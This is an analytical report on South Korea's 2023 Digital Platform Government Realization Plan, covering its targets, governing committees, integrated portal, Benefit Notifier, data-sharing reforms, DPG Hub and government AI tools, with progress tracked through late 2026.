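# South Korea's Digital Platform Government Realization Plan of 2023: what it promised and how far it was carried out

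## The plan, its targets and the bodies responsible for it

Digital Platform Government (DPG) was the Yoon Suk Yeol administration's programme for joining up South Korean government data and services on common digital platforms that private firms could also use. Its master plan, the Realization Plan (디지털플랫폼정부 실현계획, also translated as "implementation plan" or "roadmap"), came out on 14 April 2023. A presidential committee drew it up with the ministries, and most of its targets were due in 2026.

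South Korea already had one of the most developed online governments in the world. *Starting the Journey to Digital Platform Government*, a June 2023 slide presentation by the Presidential Committee on DPG, cites the country's first place in the OECD's Digital Government Index. By 2023 some 16.3 million people, about a third of the population, had used the government's chatbot assistant, according to the OECD's *Digital Government Review of Korea*. But each ministry had built its own computer systems, using its own staff or an affiliated agency, and these systems exchanged data badly, though some were excellent (the OECD singles out tax and budget accounting). There were 17,090 public information systems in 2022, according to Jeong's *Digital Platform Government Promotion and Response Direction as a National Task* (2023).

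Citizens faced the same fragmentation: they paid national taxes on a site called Hometax and local taxes on Witax, and applied for welfare on Bokjiro. Within government, Asia Economy, a business daily, reported in May 2023 that the courts sent family-relation certificates to the executive branch as PDF files, and staff in local offices typed the contents in by hand.

In this report, a platform is a shared base on which other people build their own products, as app developers do on a smartphone's app store. An API is an interface through which one computer system requests data or a service from another. Cloud computing means using processing power and storage from a shared pool of machines over a network, instead of running a separate server for each system. Hyperscale AI is the Korean policy term for very large AI models, mainly language models.

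"Platform government" is modelled on the app store. The American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed the idea in 2011, contrasting government as a vending machine, which offers few choices at high prices and lets customers do nothing but put money in, with government as a bazaar where many traders offer their goods. *A Policy Study on the Implementation of Domestic Digital Platform Government* (Seo, 2023) defines it as a government that uses technology to put its resources in one place, so that people inside and outside the public sector can take part and work together. A government that put every form online but gave outsiders nothing to build on would therefore not meet this definition.

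### From pledge to plan

Yoon made DPG a campaign promise in January 2022. The transition committee set up a task force on it, and the new government made it the 11th of its 120 national tasks. A presidential decree of 1 July 2022 provided for the Presidential Committee on the Digital Platform Government (the DPG Committee), which started work on 2 September under Koh Jean. Cha, in *President Yoon's Direct Digital Platform Government Committee Launched*, reports that Ryu Je-myung, head of the committee's promotion team, promised "a practical committee" that would develop the main tasks directly with the president. Drafting of a roadmap began in October. In January 2023, Koh (2023) promised the roadmap for early that year in *Korea’s new innovation strategy*, an article for the World Economic Forum. On 14 April the committee presented the finished 83-page plan to Yoon at the Blue House guest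 house.

The committee had 23 members. Nineteen were private-sector experts, and the other four were the interior, science and finance ministers and the head of the privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Another 53 specialists from industry, universities and research institutes sat on its six subcommittees. The secretariat's 64 staff came from 14 ministries, three local governments and 14 public institutions. Agencies outside the committee were responsible for much of the technical work. One of them, the National Information Society Agency (NIA), lists among its DPG duties the benefit alerts, public-sector MyData (a scheme that lets people send their own records to an organisation they choose) and the move to cloud-native systems.

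On paper, the committee was a coordinating body with little power to give orders. The OECD describes it as one and lists the stronger powers under the interior ministry, which ranks digital investments, approves digital projects and can require outside reviews of them. The ministry's mandate comes from two acts of parliament, while the committee rested on a decree. Koh had access to the president and a mandate to bargain. Asia Economy's reporter saw papers full of notes on the negotiations with each ministry. The arrangement was also awkward because the minister with the strongest legal powers over the work sat on the committee that was supposed to check it.

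On 29 May 2023, six weeks after the announcement, the committee reorganised itself into 16 task forces, each made up of committee members, subcommittee experts and officials from the ministries concerned. Asia Economy's *Digital Platform Government, Committee Operation Transitions to TF System* gives smooth execution and early results as the reasons. The ministries would do the work, while the task forces would monitor it and step in quickly when ministries disagreed with each other or with private firms.

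### Four strategies and sixteen tasks

The Realization Plan also has 16 priority tasks, but their names do not match those of the task forces. The task forces covered items such as "zero required documents" and the Benefit Notifier, a planned service to tell people which benefits they may qualify for before they ask. The plan places these items under broader headings. *디지털플랫폼정부 실행기반 조성 과제* (신, 2023), a briefing for the city corporation of Gwacheon, near Seoul, lists all 16 tasks under the plan's four strategies.

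"One government" has three tasks: to redesign administrative procedures so that digital is the default, to remove the barriers that keep data inside each ministry, and to build common infrastructure. The main part of that infrastructure is the DPG Hub, a top-level platform for connecting public and private data, services and AI tools. The committee put procedure first because earlier computerisation had left the rules unchanged. According to the passages of the plan that Jeong reproduces, 5,964 kinds of statutory application had an office visit as the normal route and online filing as an option, and 332 laws required an original document rather than an electronic copy. People could therefore still have to visit an office after a ministry had finished a new system, until the law was amended.

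"A smart government for me", the strategy that most directly concerns citizens, has six tasks. The plan's best-known promises come from two of them, which are to provide services in one place with one application and to offer personalised services without people having to ask. The other four are access for everyone, routine use of data and AI in administration, more open and participatory decision-making, and regional innovation.

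The "public-private growth platform" strategy has five tasks: a platform for tackling social problems jointly with firms and citizens; wider private use of public data and services; digital twins (computer models of real things, such as a road network, fed with data from them); support for GovTech companies, which build technology for public services; and adoption of the newest private-sector AI by public bodies. The last strategy, trust and security, has two tasks: stronger rights over personal data and a security system suited to open, shared data.

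The committee's June 2023 presentation groups some of the tasks differently. For instance, it moves regional expansion to the growth platform. A task-by-task check of the plan therefore needs to start from one version of the list.

### The targets for 2026

The headline numbers come from the Presidential Committee on DPG, except for the 220 opened services, which Asia Economy reported on the day of the announcement. In the table, "activity" targets measure work done by the government, and "result" targets measure changes outside the project.

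| Target for 2026 | Kind | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 types of public service integrated | Activity | Services connected to a single portal, however many people use them there |
| 1,021 benefits notified | Activity | Benefits the Benefit Notifier covers, as opposed to people who go on to receive them |
| 2 trillion won saved a year | Result | Citizens' time and costs; an estimate, so the method matters a great deal |
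| Public-sector paper use cut by 50% | Result | Paper consumed, against a baseline year |
| 70% of relevant systems cloud-native | Activity | Systems built to run on cloud infrastructure as small, replaceable parts; the share depends on which systems are "relevant" |
| 220 services opened to private apps | Activity | Services such as vehicle-inspection bookings that firms can offer in their own apps |
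| 10,000 SaaS firms | Result | Companies selling software by subscription over the internet |
| Five AI unicorns | Result | AI start-ups that investors value at a billion dollars or more |
| 2 billion dollars of DPG exports | Result | Foreign sales, given an agreed idea of what a DPG export is |

Ministries can complete the four activity targets by themselves, and could do so without citizens noticing any change. They have less control over the five result targets. Three of these concern industry, and whether Korea has five AI unicorns in 2026 depends far more on investors than on a government portal. Only the other two, saving 2 trillion won and halving paper use, would show the plan changing how people deal with the state or how the state works.

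Several targets are also loosely defined. The committee promised 10,000 SaaS businesses on one slide and 10,000 GovTech companies "including SaaS" on another, which is a different and probably easier target. 신 gives the deadline for halving paper as the end of the president's term, which would have run into 2027. Asia Economy ties the 2 trillion won to the end of attached documents, while Shin, in *Government to create one-stop website for services*, ties it to the integrated service as a whole. The committee also listed "100% security", which no test could confirm, among its expected achievements for 2026.

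### What was due each year

The committee wanted visible results in 2023. It planned to open data that businesses had long asked for, such as business and vehicle registration details, and to begin a digital link with the Supreme Court so that family-relation certificates and land-register entries would arrive as data instead of PDFs. It also announced 26 "People's Dream" projects worth 143.5 billion won, including a single portal for youth policy and an AI assistant for welfare work.

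The plan scheduled the major development work for 2024. That year, the government was to combine Hometax, Bokjiro and Gov24 (the existing general services portal), build the DPG Hub, and give officials their own hyperscale AI. The committee also scheduled a rebuild of the common administrative system that local governments use.

By 2025 the programme was supposed to reach what the committee called its mature stage, with fully online applications that needed no attached papers, a digital substitute for the registered seal that Koreans stamp on formal documents, routine data analysis in policy design, and digital twins for transport, safety, energy and cities. "Zero trust" security, under which a system keeps verifying users and devices, even those already inside the network, was due the same year.

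The schedule was tight. The single portal and the paperless procedures needed shared data, which in turn needed changes in the law, yet the committee allowed about a year for each stage. The schedule set intermediate steps only through 2025 and gave just totals to reach for 2026, so there would have been very little time to recover from a delay in 2024.

### Seo's classification

Late in 2023, Seo Hyeong-jun, a researcher at Inha University, tried to determine how much of the plan was platform government in O'Reilly's sense and how much was better-connected online government. Seo derived four types of platform from earlier studies and from foreign and Korean cases. An integrated-system platform joins up government systems and websites. A data platform releases public data for others to use. A communication platform, such as a petition site, carries citizens' views to government. A co-creation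 platform lets government and outsiders develop policies or services together. Seo then assigned one type to each of the plan's 16 tasks, based on their descriptions.

Twelve were classified as integrated systems, two as data platforms (removing the data barriers, and private use of public data and services), one as communication and one as co-creation. Seo worries that under such a lopsided plan the government could replace its technology but leave its structure unchanged. Seo compares this to manufacturers that saw Apple's success and built their own platforms, but neglected the outside developers who would have made those platforms worth using.

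Seo concedes that the types behind the figure of twelve overlap, that one researcher's judgement determined the sorting, and that counting tasks does not account for their relative weight. It is also hard to see why support for GovTech companies, digital twins, the adoption of private AI, personal-data rights and security count as integrated systems. Without those five, the group would have seven tasks, which is still more than any other group but no longer three-quarters of the plan. The finding therefore holds in direction, but I think twelve overstates its size. The targets also support that direction, since only one of the nine in the table, the 220 opened services, directly measures what outsiders can build on.

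### Who was responsible after Yoon

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, before the 2026 deadlines, and Lee Jae-myung won the election that June. On 13 August the new government published 123 national tasks. DPG's nearest successor among them is "the world's No. 1 AI government". 정 (2025), in *디지털에서 AI로, 다시 살펴볼 보완점*, points out that the interior ministry leads this task, although the science ministry leads most of the related AI tasks. This continued the earlier arrangement in one respect, since the interior ministry had held the legal powers throughout.

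Coordination moved to the National AI Strategy Committee, created by a decree that took effect on 4 September 2025. The decree also repealed the rules of an earlier National AI Committee, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Presidential Decree No. 35735 establishing National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee*. The new committee, which the president chairs, has wider powers than its predecessor. Shin & Kim's *‘AI 컨트롤타워’ 국가인공지능전략위원회 구성 본격화* (2025), a law firm's briefing, lists coordinating AI policy between ministries and checking progress and results among the added powers.

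It is unclear whether or when the DPG Committee was formally dissolved. Its website was still online in mid-August 2025, and the September decree replaced a different body, so the decree does not show when the committee ended. No known document assigns the 2023 targets to a named successor.

The subject matter is easier to follow. Public-sector AI is one of twelve areas in the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028 (국가인공지능전략위원회, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, 2026). After a fire at a government data centre stopped 709 systems in September 2025, Lee told the same committee to redesign the state's information systems from the ground up, as the opening of *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026) records. A year later the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said it was time for policies that people could feel, and named civil petitions and national taxes (박, *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등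 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*, 2026). The Realization Plan had promised to include both in a single portal.

The new committee found 288 of the AI action plan's 326 tasks on schedule for the first quarter of 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Deputy Prime Minister Baek Kyun to Also Serve as AI Strategy Committee*. It had 31 lead ministries assess themselves and submitted their answers to expert subcommittees. The count doesn't measure progress on the 2023 targets.

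The OECD warned about this kind of turnover, saying that frequent changes in the national agenda put initiatives at risk and can waste what governments have invested. Korea has gone through Government 3.0, the Digital New Deal and DPG in little more than a decade. The OECD's reviewers also saw a danger of new silos as governments change and new committees form around new goals. They recommend taking stock of past work and building on the five-year plan that the Electronic Government Act requires of the interior ministry whoever is president.

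The 2021 to 2025 edition of that statutory plan, which predates Yoon's presidency, already promised proactive notice of benefits, MyData, and the move of all public-sector systems to the cloud. Ministries were therefore already under orders to do some of what they delivered after April 2023, which also makes it harder to tell how much DPG itself added.

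## One portal, and benefits offered before people ask

Ministries had begun combining services for citizens before the Realization Plan. In 2020 the interior and health ministries piloted a service in 20 local governments that let people search and apply for various kinds of pregnancy support in one place, according to Jo, in *One-Stop "Pregnancy Support Service"... Online Application for Infertile Couples' Treatment Cost Assistance*. Subsidy24, a section of the Gov24 portal, let people who logged in and gave consent check more than 7,000 benefits for themselves and their families, according to dgovkorea.go.kr's *Subsidy 24*. It also had a proactive service for vulnerable groups, but other users had to look for benefits themselves. The DPG Committee promised to tell everyone about their benefits before they asked.

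### Integrated, proactive and personalised

The committee treated three promises as one, although a ministry can keep each separately. An integrated service brings the work of several agencies into one place with one login. In a proactive service, the government contacts the citizen first. A personalised service tailors its offer to the person's circumstances.

In July 2025, for instance, the government gave out consumer coupons to help household budgets. Subscribers to Gukmin Biseo ("people's secretary"), the interior ministry's notice service, could learn in advance how much they would receive, and people could subscribe on its website or in one of 17 apps (Financial News, *From the 19th, 'Gukmin Biseo' Provides Information on Consumer Coupons*, 2025). The notice was proactive and personalised, but it was not integrated, because subscribers still had to apply for the coupon elsewhere. A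 one-stop service for building factories, which Koh Jean, the committee's chairman, described to Asia Economy in May 2023, would be integrated but not proactive. It would suggest sites to suit the applicant and handle the permits from preparation to decision, but only after a business owner asked.

Two of these qualities have headline targets: 1,500 connected services for integration, and 1,021 benefits in the Benefit Notifier for offering benefits before people ask. No target measures whether the offers fit the people who receive them.

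### From a link to a finished application

At the launch, Asia Economy reported that the government would "link and integrate" the 1,500 services by 2026, two tasks that take very different amounts of work.

The simplest portal only links to other sites. A Gov24 user, for example, clicks through to the tax site Hometax, logs in again and looks for the right form. A common login removes the second login. One system checks the user's identity and sends the other site a signed confirmation, which that site matches to its own record of the user. The user still has to use several sites, each with its own forms. To let people apply in one place, the portal must also display the form, send the answers to the responsible agency in a format its computers accept, and return the decision. The next step is to reuse information, with the agency getting supporting facts from other public bodies so that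 applicants don't have to attach anything.

Linking to a service requires almost no work from the ministry that owns it, while the later steps require changes to the ministry's systems and often to the law. Yet a government could report 1,500 "integrated" services after any of these steps. Checking the target would mean going through the services to see whether a person can get from login to decision without leaving the portal.

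The first known funding proposed for the portal covered only the login. Asia Economy reported that in August 2023 the government proposed 34.4 billion won in the 2024 budget for a platform that would let people use Gov24, Hometax, the welfare site Bokjiro and the jobs site Employment24 with a single login. The proposal does not show that the platform was built. The timing was also awkward, because the committee had scheduled the merger of the main sites for 2024, the same year the money would first become available.

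Applications had apparently not moved to one place by June 2026. When the health ministry began a new round of welfare notices that month, it told recipients to apply at a community centre or on sites such as Bokjiro and Employment24 (Lee, 2026, *South Koreans can now receive regular welfare service alerts through membership program*). A common login may well have worked across these separate sites by then. No known official count shows how many of the 1,500 services a person can complete in a single portal.

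The OECD's *Delivering human-centred and proactive public services* praises Korean services for their accessibility, scalability and transparency, but likewise identifies integration, along with user involvement, as an area to improve. The OECD's *Assessment and recommendations* attributes the poor integration to the ministries' separate systems, which a shared login does not replace.

### Zero attached documents and the 2 trillion won

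Baek's *Digital platform committee vows to offer paperless gov't services* quotes Koh as saying in February 2023, "Our goal is to ensure that people do not submit documents." Koh blamed the government's systems for the paperwork. Under the committee's rule, people would not have to get a document from one agency and submit it to another if the public sector already held the information. Koh told Asia Economy that the rule would also cover applications at banks and associations that ask for government certificates.

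In practice, the applicant consents, the agency handling the application requests the relevant fact from the agency that holds it, and an official or a program checks the answer. This can protect privacy better than paper certificates do. For example, to approve a birth grant, an office needs to know that a child is registered to the applicant, but a full family certificate reveals much more.

The committee expected to save citizens 2 trillion won a year in time and costs. Asia Economy reported the figure without a calculation, and no published calculation is known. Two trillion won is about 39,000 won for each of some 52 million residents, or four hours' pay at the 2023 minimum wage of 9,620 won. Office workers with children had to take at least half a day's leave to visit an agency, according to dgovkorea.go.kr's *Subsidy24, the Beginning of the Era of Digital Platform Government*. The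 estimate is therefore equivalent to saving every resident one such visit a year. That seems high for a country where many people already applied online, though valuing people's time above the minimum wage would lower the number of visits.

A proper estimate of the saving would need the number of applications of each type, the documents attached to each, the time and fees per document, and a value for an hour of people's time. It would also have to leave out anyone who already got the documents online. Without those figures, nobody can establish in 2026 whether the saving happened.

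### How the Benefit Notifier works

The Benefit Notifier needs a person's consent to use their records, and their relatives' consent to cover family benefits. It compares facts such as age, address, household and income with the conditions of each benefit and sends a notice when they match. In the original design, the citizen then applied and the agency in charge decided. Koh told Asia Economy that the committee would begin with 1,021 of the roughly 10,000 benefits, those that central government provides.

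Much of the Benefit Notifier's work needs no AI, although the committee presented it as an AI service. Eligibility for a grant might depend on having a newborn, living in a certain city and earning less than a certain amount. An ordinary program can check these conditions, and an official can trace a mistaken notice to the condition that caused it. AI is more useful where the input is ordinary language. The AI version of Gukmin Biseo interprets the context of everyday questions and recommends matching benefits, according to Seoul Shinmun's *몰라서 못 받는 일 없도록… AI가 '복지 혜택' 찾아준다* (2026). A language model could also help turn thousands of local announcements into checkable conditions, although someone would have to review the results, and fixed rules are safer for the final eligibility check.

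The health ministry's Welfare Membership, a separate notice service that began in September 2021, shows how notifying people about benefits can go wrong. Lee reports that its notices come from a simulation on public records, and that the formal review after an application may reach a different answer, so some people will apply because of a notice and be refused. The service also missed people who became poor enough to qualify after they enrolled, because the ministry used to check income and assets only at enrollment. It did send notices after a birthday or a change of address.

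In 2026 the ministry began rechecking income and assets twice a year. The first round covered about 1.34 million people and produced some 790,000 suggestions for 530,000 households. Some of those households probably knew about the benefits already, so these figures don't measure how many people the old method had missed. Checks twice a year are also slow for anyone in sudden need. In one of the committee's illustrations, a Mr Kim loses his job and gets a notice about job-seeking benefits and emergency support. If he lost his job just after a check, he could wait nearly six months for the next one. The Benefit Notifier needs to receive employment records promptly to work as illustrated.

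People who are offline are harder to reach. Koh's answer in 2023 was to send digital helpers to older people, teach digital skills in community and welfare centres, and give assistive devices to people with disabilities. Asia Economy's *If You Are Near an Isolated Youth, Try Requesting Help* reports that the committee and the health ministry launched the Welfare Crisis Alert App nationwide in June 2024. Users can report their own or a neighbour's hardship or isolation, and local welfare officials verify the report and arrange help. The app can reach people whom no database flags, if someone with a phone notices them.

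Official statistics cover this group poorly. *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서*, the interior ministry's report on how people use online government, draws on a survey of 4,000 people aged 16 to 74. The sample excluded people aged 75 and over, who are among the most likely to need in-person help at a counter.

### A parent applying for postnatal care

Asia Economy illustrated the plan with the state's postnatal helper service, which sends someone to the home to look after a new mother and her baby. In its example, when a fictional Ms Lee had her first child, she had to know that the service existed, get a family-relation certificate and a birth certificate, leave the baby with relatives and deliver the papers in person. With her second child, she applies without the certificates because the office can get the information from other public bodies.

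Not having to attach documents saves Ms Lee errands when she has just given birth, which is a real improvement. But she still has to start the process herself. For the service to be proactive, the Benefit Notifier would have to contact her in good time. A notice triggered by the birth registration could arrive after the days when she most needs help, so pregnancy records would be a better trigger.

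The helper is also only one of many benefits. The southwestern city of Jeonju's guide for residents lists 31 kinds of pregnancy and birth support, from health checks before marriage to a cut in electricity bills and tax relief on buying a home (전주시, 2026). A parent who hears about the helper may still miss the rest. Foreign residents' eligibility depends partly on health insurance, according to *What foreign parents can claim when having a baby in Korea* (Yoon, 2026), so a check of family records alone would give some of them the wrong result.

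In August 2026 the government was preparing to go further with a new service that would check parents' eligibility for help with postnatal care costs and apply on their behalf. Edaily's *산후조리비·청년지원금 등 신청 자동으로 해준다* (2026) reported that parents would no longer need to visit an office to claim this help, which is cash from local governments and separate from the helper's visits.

### The People's Dream projects

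The 26 People's Dream projects of 2023 were meant to use AI and data to address everyday inconveniences and problems such as disasters and public safety. Their budget was 143.5 billion won, or about 5.5 billion won per project. That average is a sixth of the sum proposed for the common login platform.

The youth policy platform was to gather schemes scattered across ministries and regions, recommend suitable ones, send notices and take applications. As planned, it would combine all three promises for one age group. It also fitted awkwardly with the goal of a single portal, because it gave young people another site to know about, and the Benefit Notifier later covered youth benefits too. No known evaluation tracks the results of the 26 projects, so the budget and project list show only what the government planned to do.

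### What people could use by December 2026

The interior ministry began serious work on the Benefit Notifier in January 2024. It planned to offer the service within the year through private apps that people already used, without a separate sign-up, according to Asia Economy's *Benefits You Didn't Receive Because You Didn't Know, Government Informs Through 'App'*. The ministry roughly kept to that schedule. Asia Economy's *IBK, Public Service 'Benefit Notifier' for Job Seeking, Childbirth, and Moving* reports that by January 2025 the state-backed bank IBK was offering the service for those three events. Hana Bank followed in February with notices, applications and results in a single app, according to Asia Economy's *Hana Bank Launches 'Benefit Notifier' Service on Mobile App Hana One Q*.

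Users of IBK's version entered their own eligibility details to see what they could claim, so it was less proactive than its name suggests. In May 2026, Asia Economy's *Find Hidden Subsidies and Reduction Benefits* still advised readers to check eligibility and application periods separately.

Coverage grew quickly. By April 2026, when the tax app Samzzumzzum joined, the Benefit Notifier covered about 6,000 benefits, according to Asia Economy's *Samzzumzzum Launches 'Government Benefits Notifier'*. The target was 1,021 benefits from central ministries. It has probably been met, but the total alone doesn't prove it because the 6,000 include local benefits.

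The government now runs at least three notice services side by side. The table also includes figures for Gukmin Biseo from 한 (2026), *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서…생활밀착형 행정 알림 19종 확대*.

| Service | Ministry | What it sends | Latest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit Notifier | Interior | Benefits a person may qualify for | Over 4.15 million users, September 2026 |
| Gukmin Biseo | Interior | 130 types of reminder and official notice, through 21 apps | 19 million members since 2021, November 2026 |
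| Welfare Membership | Health | Welfare services a person may qualify for | 1.34 million people checked in the first regular round, 2026 |

About 8% of the population uses the Benefit Notifier. The service was meant to help people receive benefits they would otherwise have missed, but this figure does not measure how many users did.

A pilot of automatic applications began on 1 December 2026. Edaily had given late November as the earliest date, and Seoul Shinmun had expected October. According to *출산축하금·입영지원금 신청 안 해도 받는다…정부24 자동 신청 도입* (김, 2026), a person consents once in advance, and the system then checks eligibility, files the application and lets the person follow the result. The pilot covers 19 local-government benefits for pregnancy, childbirth and childcare, larger families, moving house and military enlistment. They include Incheon's transport money for pregnant women, Sejong's birth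 grant and Daejeon's discount on water bills for families with several children. Nineteen is a tiny share of 6,000, and the interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, called the pilot a starting point.

The health ministry has announced a larger change for 2027, when parents will no longer have to apply for child allowance or parental benefit. In the committee's 2023 illustrations, citizens still had to apply. The ministry opened a public contest in November to name the policy, according to Edaily's *'알아서 주는 복지급여' 이름은?* (2026).

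## Shared data, the DPG Hub and AI for officials

A city can pay a birth grant without an application only if it can check a birth record that another agency holds. The DPG Committee blamed the law in large part for the lack of such checks, so it promised to change the rules as well as the computer systems.

### The default answer to a request for data

The Electronic Government Act already required Korean agencies to give their administrative data to other agencies that needed it, and barred them from collecting again what they could reliably get elsewhere, as the OECD's *Improving data governance, sharing, and use* explains. But an agency that wants data must apply to the interior ministry for permission, and the ministry consults the agency holding the data before deciding. Personal data also requires the person's consent.

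Rules on purpose and confidentiality gave officials more to fear from sharing data than from refusing. A purpose rule lets an agency use data only for the reason it collected it, so a tax office could not simply pass incomes to a welfare office looking for poor households. A confidentiality rule forbids officials to disclose what they learn at work, and can cover disclosure to another ministry as well as to the public. Asia Economy's *Integration of Over 1,500 Public Services by 2026* reports that the committee promised to comprehensively revise both kinds of rule.

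Its replacement was negative-list data sharing, under which agencies would share data by default and the law would limit exceptions to categories such as personal data, trade secrets and national security. An agency refusing a request would have to show that an exception applied, whereas previously the requesting agency had to justify its request.

However, personal data is one of the exceptions, which limits how much the change could help fulfill the plan's best-known promises. Agencies would still need consent or a specific legal basis to exchange records of births, incomes and households. The new default would help more with data such as traffic counts.

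신's briefing for Gwacheon's city corporation lists two measures to make agencies follow the new default. First, agencies would have to undergo a "data sharing and use impact assessment". 신 suggests the corporation could also use the assessment's criteria to rate its own openness. Second, officials who shared data would be immune from liability unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. In December 2023 the government was still trying to pass this immunity as part of a DPG special act.

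### What became of the special act

The special act does not appear to have become law. *데이터 정책 거버넌스의 과제* (이, 2026) lists 13 Korean laws on data, one of them still a draft, and the special act is not among them. The OECD's list of the main laws on data sharing also omits it. It is unclear whether the bill ever reached a vote.

The government made narrower changes through other laws. In June 2023, according to Jeong, it sent parliament amendments to the Public Data Act and the Data-Based Administration Act, and revised the decree on how officials run administrative work without needing a vote there. The OECD reports that by 2025 the government had issued 23 decrees and lower-level rules to cut unnecessary paper and had submitted four bills to make electronic documents count as originals. It was also preparing to let agencies check bank accounts electronically, so that benefit applicants would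 no longer have to copy their passbooks. A decree cannot override an act of parliament, so where an act required a paper original, the change still depended on the bills.

While the government was pushing for more data sharing, it was also tightening the privacy rules that govern it. To join two sets of records about the same people, agencies need an identifier that appears in both, which in Korea is the resident registration number. Recent amendments restrict the use of that number and require agencies to anonymise shared data or pseudonymise it by replacing names and numbers with codes. Several institutions told the OECD's reviewers that combining datasets had become harder. The privacy commission, which enforces these rules, had a seat on the DPG Committee.

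The law was also probably not the main obstacle. When the OECD asked 13 public institutions for their top three barriers to using data, 62% named a lack of information about which datasets exist, and 54% named a need for help with access procedures. Relatively few named laws and regulations. The survey is small and may understate legal barriers, since an agency that doesn't know a dataset exists can't be refused access to it. Still, the answers suggest that a good internal catalogue would have helped sooner than a special act.

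The problem continued under the next government, and in February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan said that data law was scattered across several acts and its oversight split among four committees, which confused the officials who had to apply it. In May the government announced a twice-yearly ministerial meeting on data, chaired by the prime minister, with three committees under it. 이, a professor at Korea University, doubts that a meeting without a permanent secretariat can settle disputes between ministries, and expects the committees' work to overlap. According to Shin & Kim, the government planned to pass a National Data Framework Act in the second half of 2026, but there is no known report of its passage.

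### A certificate from the courts

Koh told Asia Economy that the data-sharing barrier between the executive and the courts would be removed first, starting with the family relations certificate. Under the old arrangement, for example, when a parent applied to a district office for support and the office needed proof that the child was theirs, an official retyped the details from the courts' PDF.

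A PDF preserves the look of a page. A program can often extract the words, but it may not be able to tell which name is the parent's and which is the child's. Retyping the information solves that problem but takes time and introduces mistakes, and one wrong digit in a birth date could make an eligible child look too old.

The same record sent as data has labelled fields for the parent's name, the child's name, the date of birth and the relationship. The office's system can compare these with the application and alert the official only if something doesn't match.

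The committee wanted this work to start in 2023, but it had no authority over the courts and needed the Supreme Court to cooperate. According to the OECD, by 2025 people could have more than 139 types of record, including proof of birth and family relationships, sent automatically through APIs to public agencies and essential services such as banks. This is good evidence that many applicants no longer have to fetch the certificate, but officials may still retype it, because an API can deliver a PDF as easily as labelled fields. It is unknown how far the planned link for land-register entries progressed.

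Sending data also changes the records an agency keeps. A paper file contains the certificate that justified the decision. If an official only looks up the fact, the agency has to record what the court's system returned that day, or nobody can check the decision later. Jeong, an archivist at a regional education office, argues that the public records law needs to change to suit DPG.

### Inside the DPG Hub

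The committee wanted a hub so that each system would need only one connection. Connecting each pair of the government's 17,090 systems separately would take about 146 million links, although most pairs have nothing to exchange. Song Ho-cheol of the software company Douzone Bizon, who was leading the project in June 2023, said the aim was to connect all the systems, according to Daum News' *Korea to introduce hyper-scale AI for government administrative services* (2023).

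The table combines the committee's plans with a project description hosted by India's National E-Governance Division.

| Part of the DPG Hub | What it does |
|---|---|
| API gateway | Receives requests and passes them securely to the right system |
| Common authentication | Lets users prove who they are once for all connected services |
| Catalogue | Lists the available APIs and describes the data behind them |
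| Data lake | Stores large amounts of data from different sources for analysis |
| Test environment | Gives developers cloud computing power and tools to try out a service |
| AI access | Lets services use hyperscale AI models |

Koh gave the example of a start-up using the Hub to build a service that recommends safe driving routes. Its developers would search the catalogue for police traffic data, combine it in the data lake with driving-habit data from navigation companies, and then build a trial version in the test environment.

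Once the app is public, it sends a request to the gateway whenever a driver enters a destination. The gateway checks which app sent the request and whether it has permission, forwards the request to the police system and returns the answer. The start-up can therefore use the data without knowing how the police built their system, and the police avoid making a separate connection for every app. But the Hub can pass on only what the police agree to provide and keep up to date, and a gateway failure would cut off every app that relies on it.

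In 2023 the government set aside 500 million won for the Hub's design and roadmap, and built a test environment and a data lake as separate projects. It began merging these in 2024. Asia Economy's *Public and Private Data Fusion* reports that three services were due to use the data lake that year, for infertility care, traffic safety and exports by small firms. Four consortia were to develop other services using APIs. The Realization Plan had scheduled the Hub's construction for 2024, but by then the committee expected to finish the first phase in the first half of 2025.

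No known announcement confirms that the first phase was finished, and no figures are known for how many systems were connected or requests handled. The National AI Strategy Committee's action plan suggests that the DPG Hub fell well short of its purpose, although the relevant passage does not mention the Hub. The plan calls for a top-level platform covering public and private data. It explains that the country already has about 200 data platforms and a portal linking them, with poor standardisation and out-of-date contents. Many ministries have neither a duty nor a budget to connect.

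The action plan gives the science ministry until the end of 2026 to build and start running a "national data integrated platform" that shows where to find all data useful for AI. This overlaps with the Hub's catalogue, which suggests that agencies were not using that catalogue widely.

### An AI trained on official documents

The committee also promised the world's first hyperscale AI exclusively for government. Developers would train it on press releases and on documents from Onnara, the government's internal administrative system, using private companies' AI infrastructure. Koh told Asia Economy that the project would have two stages. In the pilot, developers would train a commercial model on published documents to help officials write press releases and speeches. Developers would then add internal documents, including unpublished ones, in a separate secure area. Before using the model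 in services for citizens, they would adjust it to make it more reliable and less biased.

The order was sensible because a language model can repeat parts of the text it learned from, and a leak in the pilot would reveal only what was already public. In the second stage, a secure area would keep outsiders away from the model, but an official in one ministry might still get answers containing another ministry's confidential material.

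Training also depended on how officials wrote their documents. A scanned page is an image until software recognises the letters, and a table with merged cells can turn into a string of numbers with no sign of what they measure. The committee wanted officials to create, store and publish documents in AI-readable formats from the start, including press releases and the complaint forms set by law. 신 mentions a forthcoming government guide to writing such documents. There is no published count of how many documents now meet the standard.

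The government-wide AI was due in 2024, but no known source shows that a model trained on Onnara documents entered general use that year. Agencies did build AI tools for particular jobs. Eight of the 13 institutions the OECD surveyed used AI in their internal work. Labour inspectors, for example, have a system that analyses statements from employers and workers and summarises their disagreements. A procurement tool cut document preparation time by 70%. These tools are much narrower than the assistant the committee had in mind, which makes it easier to test whether they work.

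### On-AI in 2026

On-AI, a work platform run by the interior ministry, is the closest match to the promised assistant. It combines AI with collaboration tools and the security of the government's internal network (강, *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*, 2026). Officials use it to draft minutes and reports, find and summarise material, and report to their superiors by phone (Seoul Shinmun, *‘AI 동료’에 공직사회 확 달라졌다*, 2026).

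In July 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook said that 47 central agencies would have On-AI by the end of the year (안, 2026, *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전*). Nine agencies had finished adopting it by 21 July, and Seoul Shinmun put the number at 25 on 13 October. To reach the target, the ministry had to add 22 more in about eleven weeks, after adding 16 in the previous twelve weeks. No later count is known.

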